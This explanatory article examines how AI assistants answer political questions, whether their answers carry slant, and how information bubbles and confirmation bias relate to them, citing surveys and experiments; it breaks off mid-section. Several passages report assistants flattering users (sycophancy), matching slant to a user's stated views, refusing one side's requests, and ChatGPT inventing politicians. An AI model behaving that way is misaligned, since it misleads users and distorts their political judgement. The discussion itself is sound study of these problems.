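# Information bubbles, confirmation bias and the case for politically impartial AI answers

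## How AI assistants come to answer political questions

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or Grok, is a chatbot that answers questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. People ask these assistants for recipes and computer code, but also about taxes, wars, candidates and immigration. The companies that make them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI, therefore influence what many people read about politics.

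An answer has a political slant when it leans towards one side of a political dispute. A slanted assistant could worsen two older problems. One is the information bubble, in which a person meets mostly information that fits their existing views. The other is confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, interpret or remember evidence in ways that favour an existing belief. Some researchers and developers therefore want assistants to be impartial, meaning that they favour no side on questions where people reasonably disagree. Others think this aim is confused, or even harmful.

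### How many people ask

Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February whether they "ever use" a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49% said yes. While 42% of adults used chatbots "to search for information", only 13% used them "to get news". Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reported that 15% of adults got news from chatbots often or sometimes in August, up from 9% a year earlier. Sixty-five percent never did, and 1% preferred chatbots to other ways of getting news.

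Findings outside the United States are similar. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) put weekly use for news at 10% worldwide, up from 7% in 2025, with 1% calling AI their main source. The figures come from the institute's yearly YouGov survey of almost 100,000 respondents in 48 markets (Reuters Institute, 2026). Press Gazette (2026) pointed out that this measure was not rising in Britain or the United States, which seems to conflict with Pew's American trend. Pew surveyed later in the year and counted people who "sometimes" get news this way, so both may be right. Use was higher among people who placed themselves very far left (16%) or very far right (15%), which the Reuters Institute attributes largely to their greater interest in news.

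Fewer people ask about elections. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of U.S. adults were using chatbots in mid-October "for information related to the 2026 elections". The local news site FingerLakes1.com reported in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) that 76% of these users looked up candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. That last group is about 3% of adults, or roughly eight million people, though the estimate rests on only 427 respondents.

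Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) got a much larger number with a different question. It asked 1,000 American adults in March why they use chatbots to "inform yourself about politics", with "never" as one of the options, and only 56% chose "never". If the other 44% all use chatbots this way, they would be nearly everyone who uses a chatbot at all. The question was worded as if respondents already did this, which probably nudged some people into picking a reason. Van Green's 8%, on the other hand, leaves out anyone who asks about a war or a tax bill but not about the midterms. The true share of Americans who ask assistants political questions most likely lies between the two.

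Many more people see AI-written answers without looking for them. In the February survey by Pew Research Center, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (from the newsletter caucusai, 2026) reported a poll in which 15% of registered voters expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates and 62% expected to use Google Search, where such summaries can appear.

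### How an answer is made

A developer first trains the model on a very large collection of web pages, books, articles and code. The model learns facts from this collection, along with any imbalance in how the text covers a debate. If the collection holds more writing, or more fluent writing, on one side of the immigration debate, the model will more readily produce that side's points. Developers choose and filter the text, so slant can come from their selection as well as from what people have written.

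After this stage, a model only continues the text it receives. Post-training turns it into an assistant. People compare sample answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind they rated highly. Raters have their own political views, and they may also prefer answers that agree with them. That preference is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) note in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that bias from training text and raters is often unintentional, though people sometimes shape the output deliberately. Developers may also set out the character they want the model to have in public documents, usually called "constitutions" or "model specs", which Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*.

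The developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, also shape political answers. The model receives this text before every conversation, and the user does not normally see it. Anthropic, for example, has used it to steer its models away from subjective political questions. The system prompt is probably the easiest place to add or remove slant, since one new sentence changes the answers for everybody without retraining. Refusals can also add slant. Suppose an assistant will write a speech for closing the border but declines to write one for opening it. Each reply may look harmless by itself, but Fisher and colleagues warn that one-sided refusal biases the system as a whole.

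Many assistants also search the web before they answer. The software picks search terms, chooses which pages to open and condenses what it finds, so any political lean in those pages can pass into the answer. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent neutral questions to four search engines and two assistants before two elections in 2024, and counted which parties, politicians and issues came up. In the American part of the study, the mix of issues in answers from Microsoft's Copilot, which had live web access, closely resembled the mix in results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. This would be expected if an assistant inherits the lean of its search results, but the American part had only 77 assistant answers, so it is only weak evidence.

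Finally, the model uses what it has about the user, including the conversation so far and, in products with a memory, notes from earlier conversations. A remark last month about voting Republican, or about volunteering for a refugee charity, can affect today's answer on immigration. Answers also vary by chance, because models choose among likely next words partly at random. An assistant whose answers balance out on average can still give one person a lopsided answer, so a single screenshot of a bad answer is weak evidence of how the assistant usually answers.

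Outsiders can rarely tell which step produced a political lean. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, complained in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) that companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how the models choose sources. Ghosh and colleagues mention an earlier case in which Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, declined questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. Too little Russian training text, an overly strict filter or a deliberate instruction could each explain the difference.

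### What slant looks like

The question "Should our country cut immigration?" mixes matters of fact, such as how cuts would affect rents, with matters of value, such as how much weight a government should give to the interests of people who are not yet citizens. An answer can lean toward either side in at least five ways.

| Form of slant | Leaning towards a cut | Leaning against a cut |
|---|---|---|
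| Claim | "Immigration lowers wages." | "Immigration has no effect on wages." |
| Framing | Treats the matter as one of border control and pressure on housing | Treats the matter as one of labour shortages and refuge |
| Omission | Covers rents and school places, leaves out the taxes immigrants pay | Covers taxes and care workers, leaves out rents and school places |
| Tone | "Residents have real concerns, while activists insist..." | "Economists point out, while some people fear..." |
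| Source | Cites only the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration | Cites only the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours more |

Slant by claim is the only form that a fact-check can easily catch. Economists' estimates of the effect on wages vary with the group of workers and the span of years, so both unqualified sentences in the table are too strong, and a careful reader can look that up. The other forms can consist entirely of true sentences. Omission is perhaps the hardest to notice, because the reader must already know what is missing. Ghosh and colleagues argue that small nudges like these, such as a selective fact or a hidden assumption, can add up to considerable influence.

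Unequal treatment can also have an innocent cause. NPR followed Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, as he used ChatGPT to go through his ballot. On immigration, the reply listed several positions of the Republican senator Shelley Moore Capito, including support for more border enforcement, but much less on her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson. The stated reason was that Anderson had published less detail, and that filling the gap with generic Democratic positions would have meant assigning her views without evidence. Inventing a platform for Anderson would have been worse than saying less about her, even though someone who only counted words would find slant by omission.

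### Fixed, user-matched and question-driven slant

If an answer leans towards a cut, it matters a good deal whether the assistant leans that way for everyone, leans that way only for this user, or was asked to make the case for cutting.

A fixed slant is a political lean that an assistant shows to all users, whatever their views. If the assistant favors lower immigration, its answers confirm the beliefs of users who agree and challenge those of users who don't. Fixed slant is therefore an unusual source of information bubbles, because it reinforces only one side's beliefs. Its distinctive danger is scale, since it pushes everyone who uses the product in the same direction.

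User-matched slant shifts towards the views that the user has stated or implied. Johnson told ChatGPT, "I am left on that issue", before their conversation turned to immigration. He was aware of the risk, describing ChatGPT to NPR as "kind of a people pleaser". Batista worries that an assistant may select material that pushes people further the way they already lean, leaving them more confident without having learned much. With this slant, people on both sides hear agreement, which is much closer to the classic information bubble.

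Question-driven slant comes from the user's request. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican candidate for mayor. She asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. Claude supplied voter guides and advised a vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. The advice leaned left because Taylor had asked for help with a left-leaning aim. A conservative who asked for the reverse could fairly expect equally good help. In Verasight's poll, about 8% of adults said they used chatbots to gather material to win an argument, and changing the assistant's own politics would not make those requests even-handed.

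Notation from Fisher and colleagues helps distinguish these kinds of slant. Write M(x|K) for the assistant's answer to question x when it has background information K, which here means information about the user. Their condition of "uniform neutrality" is M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), meaning that the answer should stay about the same when K is replaced with different information L. User-matched slant breaks this condition. An assistant with a fixed slant, such as one that urged every user to cut immigration, would still satisfy it, so finding fixed slant requires comparing the assistant's answers with an outside standard of balance. Question-driven slant shows up when the user stays the same and x changes, for instance from "Should we cut immigration?" to "Why should we cut immigration?"

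In real conversations, the three are hard to separate. Taylor's request contained both a political view and an instruction, and an outsider reading a single transcript could not tell how much of the advice came from each.

### One answer, in private

People have read slanted newspapers for centuries, but a newspaper usually has a known reputation, and all its readers see the same article, which rivals can criticize. Search results can also be slanted, but they name several publishers and let the reader choose among them.

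An assistant usually gives one synthesised answer. Ghosh and colleagues describe this as a single authoritative voice with a finished answer, and argue that it spares users the work of comparing perspectives and spotting gaps. Users can still go to the sources when the assistant links to them. Across 27 markets, the Reuters Institute found that only 4% of all respondents always or often clicked through from chatbots to original news sources, compared with 19% for search engines. But only 9% used chatbots for news at all, so nearly half of those users said they clicked through regularly. They were also more likely than search users to do so in order to verify the news or learn about the source. People may overstate how often they check sources, but the claim that chatbot users never check is too strong.

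The exchange is also private. Editors at rival papers do not see what an assistant told Johnson, and his neighbour may have received a different answer. Critics can test an assistant with their own questions, but they cannot read the answers other people got.

Asking follow-up questions was the most common use of chatbots for news in the Reuters Institute's survey, at 42% of users, and a third of users had asked a chatbot to assess the reliability of a news source. This has the assistant judging the outlets that might correct it. But a user who wants the best case against an assistant's answer can ask for it in one sentence, which is not possible with a newspaper column.

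Developers say they want to be fair. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI promises to monitor for bias "to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral", and in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic sets the goal of "comprehensive, accurate, and balanced responses". It is less clear what would count as success. Damião and colleagues faced this problem when they began counting mentions of parties, since a fair count could mean the same number for every party or a share in line with its seats, its polling or its press coverage. Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible, but that developers can and should approximate it.

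One open question is whether impartial answers would weaken information bubbles, given that people choose their own assistants and questions. Another is whether impartiality is a coherent aim or just someone's idea of the political middle presented as neutral.

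## Information bubbles: what they are and how common they are

Whether impartial answers could weaken information bubbles depends on what a bubble is and how many people are in one. Researchers disagree about both, partly because they use the terms "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" to mean different things.

### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Eli Pariser, an American internet activist, coined the term "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. Search engines and social networks record what people click on, then show them more of the same. Conservatives and progressives each see more articles from their own side and can't easily tell what the software left out.

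The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about echo chambers in 2001. He argued that people mostly sort themselves into them. The internet gives people almost unlimited choice, so they gather with others who agree with them and hear their own opinions repeated. Sunstein later added algorithms to his account, and many researchers now treat "echo chamber" and "filter bubble" as synonyms.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks this usage hides an important difference. Pariser and Sunstein write mainly about voices that people don't hear. Nguyen calls this an epistemic bubble, a network that leaves out relevant sources, whatever the cause. Someone whose friends are all professors of aesthetics may hear about every new opera but miss the news that their country is sliding into fascism, even if those friends are all honest and well informed.

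Nguyen uses "echo chamber" only for a community whose members trust each other far more than outsiders, and whose shared beliefs include reasons to distrust outsiders. Members may often hear outsiders' views without believing them. Nguyen builds on work by the communication scholars Jamieson and Cappella, who argued that the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh's attacks on the mainstream media left his listeners dependent on him and a few approved sources. Nguyen thinks left-wing echo chambers have had less political force, but reports seeing echo chambers form around liberal activism, diets and CrossFit too.

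An echo chamber can even turn disagreement into support. Suppose a leader predicts that journalists will call the group liars. When the journalists do, the prediction comes true and the leader looks more trustworthy. Hearing the missing arguments can free a person from an epistemic bubble, but it may therefore do nothing for a person in an echo chamber, or make things worse. A balanced answer from an AI assistant would have the same problem if the user's group had already warned that AI companies are biased.

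Nguyen accepts that some filtering is useful, since most of what anyone could read is not worth reading. *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022) argues that bubbles and echo chambers are always a problem for the people inside, who should try to get out. These positions are compatible if a filter that drops only worthless sources doesn't count as a bubble. But political opponents often disagree about which sources are worthless.

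### Two hard cases

A partisan might read the other side's columnists every morning, but only to mock them. A log of this person's visits would include varied sources, so the partisan doesn't seem to be in a filter bubble. Whether the partisan is in an echo chamber, in Nguyen's sense, depends on where the contempt comes from. An echo chamber discredits outsiders simply for being outsiders, so the partisan is in one if their group teaches that everyone on the other side is stupid or corrupt, but not if they have read the columnists with some care and found them bad. An observer might not be able to tell which is the case. Nguyen points out that an anti-Nazi in Germany during the party's rise would have been right to distrust most people.

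People who read the other side to mock it may still be in an epistemic bubble. They often read whatever their friends shared because it was ridiculous, so they see plenty of the other side but little of its best case. Nguyen defines an epistemic bubble by its coverage of relevant arguments, which a count of visits does not measure.

A retired teacher might get all her news from one public broadcaster. A survey that scores people on how many outlets they use would class her as at risk. But if the broadcaster covers every party's views properly, she misses little. She is not in a filter bubble either, since every viewer gets the same programme. If the broadcaster leans to one side, she is in an epistemic bubble, though it may not match her own views. It becomes an echo chamber only if she belongs to a community that has taught her to distrust outside sources.

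Reading more outlets does not necessarily help someone in an information bubble. Nguyen borrows Wittgenstein's example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and becomes more confident with each copy. Similarly, five websites that rewrite the same agency report provide little more evidence than one. Agreement is also weak evidence when a person has selected for it, as when someone who believes in the Paleo diet trusts only people who also believe in it.

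### What the studies count

*A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers 129 quantitative studies of social media. Of these, 76 supported the existence of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. The results depended heavily on how the studies measured echo chambers.

Most of the studies (85) analysed data from the platforms. Researchers typically map who follows, likes or reposts whom and look for clusters. They measure homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, and they usually find it. Surveys and other studies that cover all the media a person uses, including television and newspapers, tend to find much less separation. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may repost only their own party's messages and still watch the same evening news as everyone else. Results can also differ within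 one platform. On Weibo, a Chinese social network, reposting was associated with polarisation and commenting with consensus.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the findings overall support the echo chamber hypothesis, but the count of 76 against 26 is weak evidence for it. Many researchers looked where division was already obvious, such as among vaccine opponents or readers of conspiracy pages. They mostly studied Twitter and Facebook, where data used to be easy to get. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that journals may also be more likely to publish positive findings. Hardly any of the studies measured distrust of outsiders, so they provide little evidence for or against echo chambers in Nguyen's sense.

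At the other extreme, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Echo Chambers and Filter Bubbles Don’t Reflect Our Media Environment* argues that very few people get caught in either, and that policymakers should drop both metaphors. This is a reasonable claim about what people see, but Nguyen objects that sceptics often use exposure data to dismiss echo chambers as well. If liberals and conservatives visit the same websites, that is evidence against epistemic bubbles, but it doesn't show that they believe what they read there.

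Surveying people directly has its own problems. Opariuc-Dan, Tasențe and Popescu (2026), in *Scroll. Like. Divide. The filter bubble effect on electoral perceptions*, surveyed 451 Romanian Facebook users before an election in 2025 about their awareness of the algorithm, variety of sources, confirmation bias and repeated engagement with similar posts. One group of younger users scored high on all four, and the researchers conclude that knowing about the algorithm does not protect people from it. They call this group the largest, but the averages they report are only possible if it is the smallest, at about 7% of the sample (some 33 people). The high scores could also come from respondents who tick high numbers on every question. Only 6.8% of those who opened the survey finished it. The study is a reasonable warning against relying on media literacy alone, but it cannot show how common bubbles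 are or what causes them.

Researchers can use automated accounts to measure exposure without relying on self-reports. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes 323 experiments with accounts that were first shown Democratic or Republican videos. Over 27 weeks, the researchers collected more than 280,000 recommendations. The two kinds of account received different amounts of partisan content, and the differences were asymmetric. Simple personalisation would treat both sides alike, so the asymmetry suggests that the recommendations depended on something besides matching videos to each account's viewing history. Because the accounts were automated, the study could not measure how this exposure affects people's opinions.

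An earlier YouTube audit by Brown and colleagues found only a modest correlation between users' ideology and the slant of their recommendations, but a centre-right lean for everyone, according to Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. The same paper notes that recent studies of search engines find that users' own preferences play a strong role, with results that vary by topic.

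Overall, the evidence suggests that like-minded clusters are common on social media, but that few people see their own side almost exclusively. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many people are in echo chambers in Nguyen's sense.

### Experiments with feeds and recommendations

Liu and colleagues tested whether slanted recommendations change people's minds by building a site that looked like YouTube and filling it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Their four experiments had 8,883 participants. In three of them, participants answered a survey and returned a week later to watch videos. Each began with an assigned video, which they could skip, and chose what to watch next from four recommendations, for up to five videos. Some participants got slanted recommendations, with three videos on the same side as the one they had just watched and one on the other side.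 Others got two from each side. The other experiment tested "rabbit holes" by assigning people a series of videos that either became more extreme or did not.

The slanted menu changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but Liu and colleagues detected no polarising effect on their attitudes. They now place the burden of proof on those who claim that algorithms polarise people. That seems a fair response to the popular claim that YouTube radicalises its users en masse. But the contrast between the menus was limited, at 75% versus 50% one-sided, and people with the balanced menu could still pick their own side every time.

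Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Putting ‘filter bubble’ effects to the test*, did find an effect. They ran similar experiments with 1,786 people in Germany and 1,306 in the United States, using real news articles about migration with the outlets' names removed. In each of five rounds, participants chose one article to read from a new set of six recommendations. One version of the software recommended articles that people with similar politics had liked, another recommended an equal mix of these and articles that people with different politics had liked, and a third chose articles at random.

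The politically matched articles made moderate participants' views on immigration more extreme than random articles did. The published coefficient is 0.17 in both countries, but it applies to someone who scores zero for political extremity, on a scale that starts at 1. For a person in the political centre, the coefficients imply a shift of about 0.13 to 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 3, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation. For someone of average extremity, the shift is about half that. Ludwig and colleagues conclude that only moderates moved, but this is less certain because the effect did not vary significantly with extremity.

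The matched articles had no detectable effect on dislike of other parties. The balanced articles reduced it among German moderates, narrowing the gap between how warmly they felt towards their favourite party and towards the rest by about five points out of 100. Among Germans with the most extreme political views, the balanced articles seem to have widened the gap slightly. The American results showed neither effect.

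Participants also undid much of the balance themselves, which suggests that offering more variety may not be enough to fix bubbles. With matched recommendations, left-wing Americans read an average of 4.5 out of five articles that people like them had liked. The average was 4.4 with balanced recommendations and 1.2 with random ones. Only right-wing participants read a clearly more varied selection when the software offered one.

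The content people see may affect polarisation more than the algorithm that selects it. In *How algorithmically curated online environments influence users' political polarization*, Kelm found that like-minded arguments polarised people more than opposing arguments did. Algorithmic selection did not generally strengthen the effect, although on one topic it polarised slightly more than random selection.

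Field experiments on real platforms have also produced mixed results. In one described by Hartmann and colleagues, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content in Facebook users' feeds during the 2020 American election and found no measurable effect on polarisation. Guess and colleagues removed algorithmic ranking from Facebook and Instagram feeds during the same election and also found no effect. But Ludwig and colleagues note that the unranked feeds contained more variety but also more hate speech and untrustworthy news, so a benefit and a harm may have cancelled out. They also cite a Facebook experiment by Levy (2021), in which seeing news from the other side made people less hostile to the opposing party. In a more recent experiment described by Liu and colleagues, Haroon and colleagues nudged over 2,000 frequent YouTube users towards balanced news. The users watched more of it,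 but their attitudes did not detectably change.

### From one sitting to several years

Liu and colleagues' participants watched videos for 15 to 30 minutes, and Ludwig and colleagues' participants read a handful of articles. People use YouTube for years, but it isn't safe to estimate the long-term effect by multiplying a small effect by a few thousand sittings, or to assume that an effect too small to detect is zero.

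Suppose that one sitting with a news feed shifts a person's opinion by an amount *e*, and that a share *r* of the accumulated shift survives until the next sitting. After many sittings, the total approaches *e*/(1 − *r*). If *e* is 0.005 standard deviations, an experiment with a few thousand people would almost certainly miss it. If half the shift survives each time, the total never exceeds 0.01 standard deviations, which hardly matters. If 99% survives, the total approaches 0.5, which would be a very large effect for a news feed. A single-sitting experiment puts a limit on *e* but doesn't measure *r*.

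The model is too simple because *e* may not stay constant. If years of use have already shifted people's views as far as they will go, another half hour would change nothing. Removing slanted content for an election season, as in the Facebook experiment, might not reverse the content's earlier effects.

Averages can also hide large effects on a small group. If 1% of viewers shifted by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would move by only 0.01 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups. Their experiments do make a large, immediate effect on ordinary viewers unlikely. Surveys that follow people for years can track long-term changes, but it is hard to separate cause from effect because people who already have strong opinions choose partisan media.

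### When the software writes the text

Studies of clusters of social media users apply poorly to AI assistants. A feed selects from what other people have written, whereas an assistant writes its own answer, and people who use the same assistant do not normally follow or repost each other through it.

The null result on recommendations is also less reassuring than it seems, because it concerns menus of videos to choose from, and an assistant usually doesn't offer a menu. Liu and colleagues report that their choice of opening video, the closest thing in that experiment to an assistant's answer, did affect the attitudes of moderates. Kelm found that like-minded arguments polarise people whether or not an algorithm selects them, which is another reason to expect a slanted answer to have more effect than a slanted menu. Researchers have since tested this directly in experiments on chatbots and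 opinion.

Other findings probably do carry over to AI assistants. People who pick agreeable articles from a balanced list are likely to pick agreeable questions too. Putting the same question to an assistant three times, or to two apps that run on the same model, is like reading Nguyen's stack of newspapers, because the answers all come from one source. An assistant that slants its answers to match the user's views resembles the Paleo dieter's circle of friends, since it will agree whether or not the user is right. The dieter at least chose those friends, whereas a user who is unaware of the matching has no reason to discount the agreement.

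If an assistant left out the same political arguments for every user, it would instead put all of its users in the same epistemic bubble. It could also contribute to an echo chamber if it taught users who ask about news outlets to distrust some of those outlets, though these users could still ask it for the missing arguments.

### The "chat-chamber" effect

Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025), in *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, propose that assistants combine both kinds of bubble. The user talks with an agreeable partner, as in an echo chamber, while software decides what the user sees, as in a filter bubble. The "chat-chamber" effect occurs when an assistant gives incorrect information that fits the user's beliefs and the user accepts it without checking.

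In one study, 50 people in India and 64 in Ireland looked up LGBTQIA+ politicians, some using ChatGPT 3.5 and others Google. When the question was whether India had ever elected an LGBTQIA+ person to a state legislature, ChatGPT gave 3 of 25 participants the right answer, while 24 of 25 found it using Google. ChatGPT was wrong every time about village councils, and it sometimes invented politicians or described straight ones as gay.

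Jacob and colleagues then interviewed 23 participants. Several ChatGPT users had believed the false claims, and few had checked them. One thought it made sense that a politician was gay, given his long hair and marital trouble. Another found it reassuring that ChatGPT gave only one answer. Google users complained about having to compare websites, but doing so also led them to check the claims.

This is good evidence that some people trusted ChatGPT too much, but much weaker evidence of a bubble. Of the 22 wrong answers about state legislatures, 16 stated that India had never elected an LGBTQIA+ member, which a sympathetic user would not have hoped to hear. Some participants said that what they learned was surprising or gave them a new perspective. The researchers did not measure polarisation, and only two of the 23 interviewees called themselves conservative, so there was no real comparison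 with people who would have found the answers unwelcome.

The instructions also made checking less likely, because they told ChatGPT users to avoid other services during the task and invited them to verify their answers only at the end. In the Reuters Institute's much larger survey, many chatbot users said they did go on to the sources. ChatGPT 3.5 is also several generations old, and many current assistants search the web before answering. Jacob and colleagues expect the effect to outlast such improvements because it comes from trust rather than from the errors themselves, and they may be right about political questions without a settled answer.

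We cannot tell from the study whether people believed ChatGPT because it agreed with them or because they believe most of what it writes. If they believe most of what it writes, an impartial answer could inform people on every side, but if they believe only answers they agree with, the people who most need an impartial answer are the most likely to reject it.

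## Confirmation bias and the questions people ask

The suspicion that people believe only the answers they agree with is much older than chatbots. Psychologists study this tendency as confirmation bias, but the term covers several habits, and an impartial answer would help with some more than others.

### Searching, interpreting and remembering

*What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on people who use AI to diagnose themselves, repeats a standard division of confirmation bias into biased search, biased interpretation and biased memory. Suppose a tenant believes immigration pushes up rents. If she looks only at cities where both have risen, her search is biased. If she accepts a weak study that agrees with her but finds fault with a stronger one that doesn't, her interpretation is biased. If a month later she remembers only the first study, her memory is biased.

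An assistant has the most direct influence over the search, because it finds and selects the material. But its answers also affect how sure people feel. *What's the Difference?* describes an experiment in which advice from AI made people more certain when it agreed with their first judgement. Some of that added certainty is reasonable, since an independent second opinion is evidence, but not if the adviser agrees with everyone.

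Confirmation bias differs from motivated reasoning, which is reasoning distorted by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. The two often occur together in politics, where people usually want their beliefs to be true, but each can occur without the other. A patient who believes he is seriously ill, but hopes he isn't, may reason towards what he hopes rather than what he believes. And people can test an idea one-sidedly even when they have no stake in it.

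### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident.

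The most common first guess was that the numbers go up by two. A student with this idea might try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, hear "yes" both times and announce the rule. But the actual rule was that the numbers increase. Only six students got it right at their first announcement, after trying eight sets on average. Another 22 announced a wrong rule, after trying fewer than four on average. When Wason told students that their rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted it more than half the time.

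The result has held up. About 20% of people solve the task at the first attempt, according to Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason’s rule-discovery task*. Their own participants did nearly twice as well after a prompt to list the properties of 2, 4, 6 and think of the opposite of each. In another version they describe, people look for two rules at once, with 2-4-6 as an example of one and 6-4-2 as an example of the other, and around 75% succeed. With 4-4-4 as the second example, only about 20% do. People seem to fail less because they refuse to be wrong than because the right alternative never occurs to them. (Researchers still use the task, and in 2026 some adapted it for people working with chatbots.)

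### When looking for a "yes" makes sense

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, think a student who tries 8, 10, 12 is often using a positive test strategy, which means checking cases where the hypothesis predicts a "yes", rather than avoiding bad news. Positive tests can still disprove a hypothesis. If the rule had been "three even numbers", a student who believed in "up by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5, heard "no" and dropped the idea. Wason designed his task so that positive tests of "up by two" could never produce a "no", because every set that goes up by two also increases.

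Outside the laboratory, positive tests are often the better way to find mistakes. Suppose that a share *p* of all cases has some property, and that a hypothesis picks out a share of the same size. Let *z*⁺ be the chance that a case the hypothesis picks out turns out to lack the property, and *z*⁻ the chance that a case it rules out turns out to have it. Since the two groups are the same size, the hypothesis wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly excludes:

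*p* × *z*⁺ = (1 − *p*) × *z*⁻, so *z*⁺ = *z*⁻ × (1 − *p*)/*p*

Whenever *p* is below one half, *z*⁺ is larger than *z*⁻, and a positive test is more likely to expose an error. For example, if 1,000 people in a city of 100,000 have a disease, a theory might predict that a certain 1,000 people have it when only 500 of them do. A doctor who examines someone from the predicted group has a 50% chance of finding a healthy person, which would prove the theory wrong, while examining someone outside the group gives about a 0.5% chance of finding a sick one.

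Klayman and Ha conclude that a test should be judged by how likely it is to prove the hypothesis wrong, whether it looks for a "yes" or a "no". The same standard works for questions to an AI assistant. "Did rents fall in cities where immigration fell?" is a positive test, but the answer could be "no". "What are the benefits of cutting immigration?" is hardly a test, because nearly every policy has some benefits and a helpful assistant will list them. Someone who reads the list as proof that the policy is good is in much the same position as Wason's students, who heard one "yes" after another.

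### The death-penalty experiment

Better questions won't help much if people dismiss the answers they dislike. In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper tested this with 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one suggesting that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports that the students mostly acknowledged the data that supported their preconceptions and ignored or dismissed the rest. Psychologists call this biased assimilation.

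The students also reported that they had become more convinced of their original positions. This second finding made the experiment famous, because it suggested that balanced evidence drives people apart. But it is the weaker of the two, because Lord, Ross and Lepper relied on the students' own reports of how much their views had changed, which people can easily misjudge. Guess and Coppock later ran large survey experiments, including one on the death penalty, in which they randomly assigned the evidence people saw. They found no backlash. On average, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence, so people can rate an unwelcome study harshly and still learn from it.

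It is also unclear whether harsh ratings are irrational. If a newspaper reports that a local man ran a mile in two minutes, readers should doubt the newspaper. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty may likewise have doubted the source of a claim that seemed unlikely to them.

### Moving apart without making a mistake

A small example shows how far differences in trust can separate two careful people. Ana and Ben both think it 50% likely that cutting immigration would lower rents. They then read a report from think tank A, which concludes that it would, and one from think tank B, which concludes that it wouldn't. Ana believes that A gets such questions right 90% of the time and B 60% of the time. Ben believes the reverse.

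By Bayes' rule, each of them should multiply the starting odds by a likelihood ratio for each report, which is the chance of seeing that report if the claim is true divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. If the two think tanks make their mistakes independently, the results are:

- Ana: 1 × (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) = 6, or odds of six to one in favour (86%)
- Ben: 1 × (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) = 1/6, or odds of six to one against (14%)

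Ana and Ben started in complete agreement, and both considered the same two reports. An assistant that summarised both reports fairly would leave them as far apart as they are now. To bring them closer, it would have to offer evidence about the think tanks' track records, and they would have to trust the assistant about that.

Trust can also change with the evidence. Suppose instead that Ana starts at 80% and Ben at 20%, and that both give think tank B an even chance of being right 90% of the time or of being no better than a coin toss. When B reports that cuts would not lower rents, Ana should fall to 63% and Ben to 10%, so they end up slightly closer on rents. But Ana's confidence that B is the reliable kind should fall from 50% to 34%, while Ben's should rise to 60%, so they will give B's next report different weight. Ana would make a mistake only if she dismissed the report entirely and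 stayed at 80%.

Disagreement after reading the same answer is therefore poor evidence that anyone is biased. This also partly explains the echo chambers that Nguyen describes, where members have learned to distrust outsiders. The members may be reasoning well from misplaced trust.

### Narrow searches

People choose what to ask before they have an answer to interpret, and Leung and Urminsky studied that choice in 21 experiments and surveys with 9,906 participants. In one, 768 people wrote down what they would type into Google about six topics, including nuclear energy, crime rates and caffeine. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the search terms leaned one way. They tended to lean towards what the person already believed, though the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24). Among people who chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation was 0.34,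 and only 8% said they had picked their words to confirm a belief. People may not know or admit their motives, but this looks more like what Wason's students did than like motivated reasoning.

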